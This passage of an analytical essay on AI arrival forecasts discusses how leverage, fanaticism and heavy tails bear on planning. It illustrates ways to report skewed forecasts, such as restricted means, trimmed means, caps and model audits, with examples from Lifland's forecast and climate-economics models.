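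Projects that keep growing are more exposed to the late tail. For example, Giving What We Can, which Ord co-founded in 2009 and whose members give part of their income to charity, has been joined by more than 10,000 people. If a project's value grew by 10% a year until AI arrived, its expected value would be infinite under any Pareto tail, even after discounting at 5%, because exponential growth outpaces every power law. No movement grows forever, so anyone who used this calculation to justify a long project would have to say when its growth stops, and the expected value could depend almost entirely on that assumption.

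Others accept Ord's wide range but think most people should still concentrate on early arrival, because their work would have more effect in that case. A post on the blog Multiplier, drawing on arguments by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives two main reasons. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each of them matters more. The work is also easier to aim, since we probably know which companies and politicians will be involved.

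The post considers whether to take a master's degree in public policy. The degree would take up 2027 and 2028 and make the student 40% more effective from then until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference. If transformative AI came at the end of 2033, used here as a median, skipping the degree would give seven years of work. Taking it would give five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is also worth seven years.

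A better method is to ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI. The post puts 15% of that importance before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% later. With these weights, taking the degree loses 15 points and gains 18 (40% of 45), so it is worth taking. The post then triples the weight of the years before 2029, because of leverage, and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. The loss rises to 45 points and the gain stays at 18, so it is better to start work at once.

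The choice depends on the leverage multiplier, not on how the last 40% is spread over the years after 2036. The degree stops being worthwhile once the multiplier exceeds 1.2. The author warns that the figure of 3 could be completely wrong, since it comes from a survey that asked a slightly different question. So the choice depends on another number that nobody can check, though people can at least discuss this one using what they know about their own work.

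Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, disputes that early arrival always offers more leverage. They compare full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. With more time, people who work on AI risk could gather more money, staff and understanding. They also estimate that a future in which humans stay in control would be worth 30–50% more if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, partly because sudden progress makes it easier for a small group to seize power. By that estimate, cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

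They think experienced researchers and policymakers may well manage that. Donors probably can't, because it is hard to spend very large sums usefully in a year or two. They judge that timelines of more than ten years offer the most leverage to people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups. So two people with the same forecast can reasonably plan for different decades.

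In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney lists considerations on both sides and suggests planning around the 30th percentile, while admitting that this is very simplistic. In the formula for preparation dates, the 30th percentile is the right choice when unreadiness is about 2.3 times as harmful as haste. Delaney also points out that the overall level of danger can change which years matter. If disaster is unlikely, most of the danger may lie in futures where AI comes unusually soon, which favours working on those. But if disaster is very likely, most of the hope may lie in futures where AI comes late.

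Ord already accepts much of the argument about leverage. He writes that neglect can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that if a project that would produce results in five to ten years was someone's best option before they considered timelines, it would remain the best about half the time. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how large the multiplier is. The multiplier depends partly on what everyone else does, because work on early arrival is less neglected once many people follow the advice to do it.

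### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

If we let outcomes in an unverifiable tail influence our choices, the most extreme ones could decide everything. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) discusses an example from Nick Bostrom with a 1% chance that civilisation could eventually support 10^52 happy lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a percentage point would then save 10^39 lives on average, which would seem to be worth more than saving a billion people for certain. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such trades fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also defines it for disasters, as the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

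The problem is worse when nobody can check the probabilities. Someone who wants to stop an AI project can point to a one-in-a-trillion chance that it destroys a vast future, and someone who wants to speed it up can reply that stopping it carries the same risk. If both stakes are unlimited, the comparison depends entirely on guesses that no evidence constrains.

But many of the probabilities in the debate about AI are far larger than this. Jones's 1% is a larger risk than most people would accept from a medicine, and he finds that substantial spending is justified even without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument about catastrophes in general. They reject one common appeal to the distant future because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, and they show that ordinary cost–benefit analysis already justifies spending much more than governments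 spend today. The objection is strong against arguments that rely on one chance in a trillion, but an argument based on a 1% risk needs a different rebuttal, such as evidence that the risk is lower.

For probabilities that really are tiny, one reply is to put an upper limit on utility, as Jones does when γ is above 1. No prize can then outweigh everything else. The price is extreme caution near the limit. With γ = 2, people who already had a thousand times today's consumption would refuse a 0.02% risk of extinction even in exchange for infinite consumption. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that some discomfort of this kind is unavoidable. Every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three faults:

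- It is reckless, and would give up any sure benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous one.
- It is timid, and may pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It is non-transitive, so that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

A bounded utility function is timid, and it can also make our choices depend on things that seem irrelevant. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that avoiding fanaticism makes rankings depend on remote events that we can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. If the bound applies to the total value of all history, the happiness of ancient Egyptians affects how close we already are to the bound, and so how much risk we should take now.

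Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, say one in 100,000. This is simple and resembles how people treat many everyday risks, but the result depends on the period over which we measure the risk. For example, a 0.1% annual risk of an AI disaster is well above the threshold, while the same risk is about one in 365,000 per day, so we would ignore it if we assessed it daily. Wilkinson argues that the alternatives to fanaticism must either rank similar gambles inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability, and a threshold has the second problem. *Exceeding Expectations* proposes a less arbitrary line based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. This is meant to keep the usual advice about expected value in ordinary cases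 without requiring us to follow it in extreme ones.

We could also look for a robust choice, one that does acceptably well under every model we take seriously. A common version picks the action with the best worst case. This avoids assigning a probability to each model, but it doesn't avoid fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) studies people who are unsure which ethical theory is right. It finds that a theory they consider very unlikely can dominate their decision whether they go by the worst case or the mean. Leaving out the most extreme evaluations before averaging helps to some extent, and choosing by the median avoids the problem completely. The same would be true for someone unsure which forecasting model is right, though a median across models would ignore a disaster that appears in 49% of them.

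How well the worst-case version works therefore depends on which models we rule out. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an AI example in which a regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay under a ceiling and that no milestone will arrive more than a year late. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

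In Gan's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times before the final model is safe enough. Even if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, this takes at least 17.2 months at the central estimate of productivity. Development can last at most 30 months, so the company can't keep both promises if productivity is below 17.2/30, or 57%, of that estimate.

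Gan also describes a policy that comes close to this limit. The company works only on safety at first. It then follows its original development path, which now takes a smaller share of its computing power because the total has grown. The productivity this policy requires is at most 21% above the minimum that any policy would need. At the lowest productivity at which it works, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The regulator needs only a lower bound on productivity that it is willing to rely on, not a probability distribution. If it can't rule out zero productivity, no policy can keep both promises.

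## How can a forecast show what its tail is doing?

A government preparing for the Automated Coder may need only an early percentile of the forecast, while someone who owns an asset that pays out every year until the Automated Coder arrives needs the mean. A forecaster doesn't know which of them will read the forecast, so any single number will mislead somebody. Medical statisticians and climate economists have developed several ways to report a skewed distribution that show how much depends on the tail. We can try them on Lifland's December 2025 forecast, again using log-linear interpolation and measuring waits from the start of 2026.

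### Percentiles and thresholds

The simplest method is to publish several percentiles, as the AI Futures Project does. The skew is then obvious, since Lifland's 10th percentile is 5 years before his median and his 90th, 2085, is more than 52 years after it. But the percentiles show only where the last tenth of the distribution starts, and some readers may take 2085 for the latest plausible date. Stating the chance of no arrival by a given date is clearer. Lifland's forecast gives a 10% chance that nobody will have built an Automated Coder by 2085, which includes the chance that nobody ever will. The interpolated chance of no arrival is 63% by 2030 and 26% by 2050.

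For other quantities, the equivalent is the chance of crossing a threshold, which Forethought uses for its results on software. One threshold is rarely enough. *Social Cost of Carbon* (Downing, Anthoff and colleagues, 2005) used a climate model called FUND to estimate, for the British government, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon. With the UK Treasury's discount rates and extra weight on losses in poor countries, the cost exceeded £35 in 40% of runs and £140 in 12%. Without discounting for impatience, the figures were 78% and 73%. The £35 threshold alone would have hidden most of the difference between the two distributions. Neither threshold shows how bad the worst runs were, and the largest estimate under the Treasury's rates was £4,155.

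Adamczewski concedes that readers will very likely remember only one number, whatever else the forecaster prints. He advises quoting the dates for a 20% and an 80% chance instead of a single median year, which would at least leave readers with a range. If there is room, he would also report how much the experts disagree. In the survey of AI researchers, the middle half put the chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

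Lifland's forecast in this form would be a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by early 2028 and an 80% chance by 2060. That is short enough for a newspaper, and nobody could mistake it for a prediction of 2032. But a reader could still misread it by averaging the two dates, which gives 2044, almost twelve years after the median.

### Stopping the clock at a horizon

Medical researchers face a similar problem with survival times. A trial usually ends while some patients are still alive, so the data don't contain the longest survival times and, as *Focused Information Criterion for Restricted Mean Survival Times* notes, researchers can rarely estimate the full mean. They often use the restricted mean instead, which counts every time longer than a horizon h as equal to h:

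restricted mean = E[min(T, h)] = ∫₀ʰ P(T > t) dt

This is the area under the exceedance curve up to the horizon. Several medical papers trace the idea to Irwin's 1949 paper *The standard error of an estimate of expectation of life*, which describes experiments in which researchers painted mice with oils and tars and recorded when tumours appeared. Irwin calculated the expectation of tumour-free life "limited to 25 weeks". In his example this was 15.4 weeks, and the limit made no difference because no mouse was still free of tumours after week 23.

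*Restricted mean survival time* (Royston and Parmar, 2013) recommended the measure for clinical trials in which a treatment's effect changes over time. For example, surgery might cause more deaths at first and fewer later, so the usual ratio of death rates depends on how long the trial runs. The restricted mean also depends on the length of the period, but the researcher has to state that length.

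With a horizon of 2050, which is 24 years away, Lifland's forecast has a restricted mean wait of 10.9 years. The 26% of outcomes with no arrival by then contribute 0.263 × 24, or 6.3 years, and the earlier arrivals contribute 4.6. With a horizon of 2085, the restricted mean is 16.9 years, with 5.9 from the last tenth of outcomes and 11.0 from the rest. Neither mean depends on the shape of the last tenth, and both would be the same if part of it were "never". Both do depend on the interpolation between percentiles, and straight lines would give 12.5 and 20.7 years instead.

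*Estimating restricted mean survival time and expected life-years lost* describes a related measure, the horizon minus the restricted mean. In medicine this is the number of years of life lost before the horizon. Here it is 13.1, the expected number of years before 2050 in which an Automated Coder exists. This may be more useful than the restricted mean to someone planning a workforce or a power station.

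The restricted mean treats an arrival in 2051 and no arrival at all as if both were arrivals in 2050. Adding its 10.9 years to the start of 2026 gives late 2036, but that isn't an expected arrival date. A forecaster who publishes only the restricted mean hides the tail, so the forecast should also give the chance of no arrival by the horizon.

A restricted mean still depends on a cut-off that can be arbitrary, and moving the horizon from 2050 to 2085 adds six years to the mean. But the horizon is part of the question, so readers can see it and ask for a different one, whereas a tail index is a claim about the world that nobody can check. *Estimating restricted mean survival time and expected life-years lost* advises researchers to choose the horizon in advance and for a clinical reason. An AI forecaster could similarly use the life of a power station or the term of a pension. Someone who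 chose the horizon after seeing the results could pick whichever one gave the preferred answer. Royston and Parmar would also let researchers explore other horizons, as long as the main one is explicit.

Another advantage of the restricted mean is that we can score a forecaster on it by 2050, when we will know how much of the 24 years passed without an Automated Coder. We can't score the full mean until the Automated Coder arrives.

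### Trimming the ends

A trimmed mean discards the same share of outcomes at each end and averages the rest. For Lifland's forecast, the average of the middle 80% is 13.6 years, whatever shape the tail has. The average of the middle 90% depends slightly on the tail, because it includes waits between the 90th and 95th percentiles. It ranges from 15.6 years, if the last tenth ends in 2100, to 16.7 years with a Pareto tail of α = 1, even though that tail makes the full mean infinite.

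Downing and colleagues reported trimmed means alongside the ordinary mean and the median. The table gives their results in pounds per tonne of carbon. All of the results give extra weight to losses in poor countries.

| Summary | Treasury discount rates | No discounting for impatience | 3% a year for impatience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 63 | 815 | 40 |
| Mean of the middle 90% | 38 | 785 | 30 |
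| Mean of the middle 80% | 31 | 713 | 20 |
| Mean of the middle 50% | 23 | 601 | 5 |
| Median | 19 | 547 | 1 |

Under the Treasury's discount rates, discarding a tenth of the runs lowers the mean from £63 to £38. Those runs had supplied almost half of the original mean. In every row of the table, the choice of discount rate changes the result by far more than the trimming does.

Even the £63 isn't the model's untouched mean, because they had already removed some extreme runs. If one run gave $100,000 a tonne, say, and the next highest gave $50,000, they assumed that the first came from an implausible combination of inputs. Some of these runs may well have been faults in the model. But a gap of that size is weak evidence of a fault when the tail is heavy. In a sample from a Pareto distribution, the chance that the largest value is at least twice the second largest is

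2^(−α)

which is 35% for α = 1.5 and 47% for α = 1.1. An analyst who drops the top run whenever there is such a gap will often be dropping a legitimate one.

For losses, trimming does discard the cases that matter. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster and otherwise no loss. The mean loss is $40 billion, but the average of the middle 90% is zero. A trimmed mean is therefore safer as a check on the ordinary mean than as a replacement for it. Downing and colleagues used their trimmed mean of £38 to help defend £35 as a lower benchmark for policy, but they could not agree on an upper one and wrote that high values "cannot simply be dismissed as outliers".

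In *Conceptual winsorizing*, Tol (2025) tried capping estimates of the social cost of carbon, a technique statisticians call winsorizing. He collected 14,152 published estimates, which run from about −$2,000 to $200 million a tonne, and based his caps on what the social cost of carbon is supposed to mean. If it is what people would pay to avoid a tonne of emissions, it can't exceed what they have. If it is a proposed tax, he argues, it shouldn't raise more than all existing taxes combined.

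| Cap on each country's figure | Mean | Standard error of the mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,434 | $7,852 | $128 |
| Everything the country could pay | $375 | $23 | $128 |
| Revenue of all its other taxes | $221 | $6 | $128 |

The ability to pay averages about $8,700 a tonne across countries, and 99% of the published estimates are below that. Yet capping the few higher estimates cuts the mean by 85% and shrinks the standard error from more than three times the mean to about 6% of it. The smaller standard error reflects only the range that the cap allows, so it shouldn't reassure anyone who doubts the cap.

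A cap with a reason behind it is better than one that drops a fixed percentage, because people can argue about the reason. Tol himself calls the tax limit more arbitrary, and notes that the caps reduce the mean because poor people can't pay. The first cap also applies only to willingness to pay, and the damage emissions do to people can exceed everything they own. Similarly, the harm an AI company does to others in a disaster can exceed its assets and insurance, which are the most a court can collect from it.

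### Plotting the mean against the cut-off

A forecaster can calculate the capped mean at many cut-offs and plot the results instead of defending one cut-off. *Analyzing differences between restricted mean survival time curves using pseudo-values* compares medical treatments this way, using whole curves of restricted means. The table shows four such curves for Lifland's forecast, each with a different Pareto tail in the last tenth.

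| Longest wait counted | α = 2 | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years (2050) | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 59 years (2085) | 16.9 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| 100 years | 19.3 | 19.6 | 19.9 | 20.0 |
| 1,000 years | 22.4 | 25.8 | 31.4 | 33.6 |
| 10,000 years | 22.7 | 27.8 | 40.5 | 47.1 |
| No limit | 22.8 | 28.7 | 75.9 | infinite |

With a 100-year limit, the choice of tail changes the mean by about eight months. The curve for α = 2 is nearly flat after a thousand years, so raising the limit further hardly changes the mean. With α = 1.1, a limit of 10,000 years still leaves out almost half of the mean, and with α = 1, every tenfold increase in the limit adds 13.6 years to the mean.

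The slope of the curve at any point is the probability that the wait is longer than the time at that point, so the curve never flattens if there is any chance that the Automated Coder never arrives.

*Discounting for Climate Change* (Anthoff, Tol and Yohe, 2009) plots a curve of this kind for the FUND model, with the cut-off being the last year of damage counted, up to the year 3000. With discounting for impatience at 1% a year, the expected social cost of carbon stabilised within a few centuries. With no such discounting and equal weight on rich and poor countries, it rose, then fell, and became more erratic as the horizon lengthened, because a handful of runs with large benefits to rich economies came to dominate the average. Earlier versions of FUND stopped at 2300, and a single estimate with that cut-off would not have shown this instability.

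A flat curve can also mislead, because in a Monte Carlo model the curve always flattens at the longest run, and a cap hidden in the inputs will flatten it earlier. Before trusting a flat stretch, we need to know whether the model could have produced any results beyond it.

### The worst the tail could do

We can also avoid choosing a tail family altogether by assuming only a longest possible wait, B, as in the earlier bounds on insurance losses and deaths. For Lifland's forecast, this gives

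11.0 + 0.1 × 59 ≤ mean wait ≤ 11.0 + 0.1 × B

| Longest possible wait | Lowest mean | Highest mean | Latest mean date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 16.9 years | 21.0 years | 2047 |
| 1,000 years | 16.9 years | 111 years | 2137 |
| 10,000 years | 16.9 years | 1,011 years | 3037 |

For someone who accepts a maximum of 100 years, the tail's shape matters little, because it can't change the mean by more than about four years. With longer maxima, the upper bound on the mean is nearly useless, partly because it puts the entire last tenth of the probability at the maximum, which no forecaster believes. One more percentile would lower that bound a lot. If Lifland had also given a 99th percentile of 200 years, the highest possible mean with a 1,000-year maximum would fall from 111 years to 39.

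Downing and colleagues suggest similar "bounding exercises" for damage that a model leaves out, such as storm damage. Average storm damage in the Netherlands is about 0.01% of GDP, and a 6% increase in wind speed might multiply it by five, to 0.05%. Most temperate countries are less exposed than the Netherlands, so if total climate damage is 1% of GDP, leaving out storms causes an error of at most about 5%. An AI forecaster could bound the effect of an omitted obstacle, such as a shortage of training data, in the same way.

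The tail share condenses all this into one percentage. The last tenth of Lifland's forecast contributes at least 35% of the mean (5.9 ÷ 16.9) under any tail, and 86% under a Pareto with α = 1.1. From either figure, readers could tell that the mean is sensitive to the tail assumption, but not how far it might move. The share also has no definite value when the mean is infinite. It is most useful when reported alongside a mean that someone has already decided to publish.

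### How to audit a Monte Carlo model

These methods show what the tail does to a finished forecast. To find out which assumptions created the tail, someone has to change the model. A short audit has four steps:

1. List every bound and cap. These include the ends of input ranges, fixed schedules, the last simulated year, limits in the code and any rule for deleting odd runs.
2. Move each one outward, first alone and then together with the others. Keep the middle of each input's distribution where it was, because stretching a uniform range also shifts its median.
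3. Swap the tail family of each important input, and of the output if the modeller fitted a curve to it, while holding the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles fixed.
4. Report which outputs change, by how much, and whether any decision changes with them.

Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion assumes a ceiling on software and fixed computing power. It also limits AI's initial boost to the pace of software progress to between 2 and 32 times, and the returns to research to between 0.4 and 3.6. One piece of evidence for the initial boost was a survey of five researchers, whose answers for overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. Forethought doubles such answers to convert them to software progress, so the highest answer corresponds to a boost of 40 times, which is above the model's limit of 32. An auditor would naturally start by changing that upper limit.

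An audit should report results like those from Forethought's rerun with a higher ceiling, where the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose while the chance of three years hardly changed.

For Lifland's forecast, the third step is to replace the last tenth with each of the tails used earlier, from a uniform one that ends in 2100 to a Pareto with α = 1.

| Output or decision | Result across the endings |
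|---|---|
| Median | 2032.5 |
| Chance of no arrival by 2050 | 26% |
| Restricted mean wait to 2050 | 10.9 years |
| Restricted mean wait to 2085 | 16.9 years |
| Mean of the middle 90% | 15.6 to 16.7 years |
| Mean wait | 17.6 years to infinite |
| Date to have emergency procedures ready, if a year's unreadiness is nine times as bad as a year's haste | 2027.5 |
| Expected payout of one unit a year until arrival, undiscounted | 17.6 units to infinite |

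The government in this example can ignore the tail, but the owner can't value the asset without a horizon, a discount rate or an opinion about α.

An auditor who moves a bound far enough can make almost any mean collapse, so the size of each move needs a justification. Good choices include a value that an informed critic has defended and a multiple that the auditor fixes before seeing the results. The auditor should also check whether the mean settles as the number of runs grows. Anthoff and Tol, in *Climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, did this with FUND and found signs that the mean doesn't settle, so they compared four rules for choosing a carbon tax instead of relying only on expected welfare.

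Comparing two models can't replace an audit, because they can give similar means for different reasons. Anthoff and colleagues compared FUND with PAGE, the model behind the British government's Stern Review of climate economics. PAGE cuts off input tails that FUND keeps, while FUND assumes that countries become less vulnerable to climate change as they develop, which PAGE does not. Over similar time horizons, these two differences roughly cancelled out and the models gave similar means.
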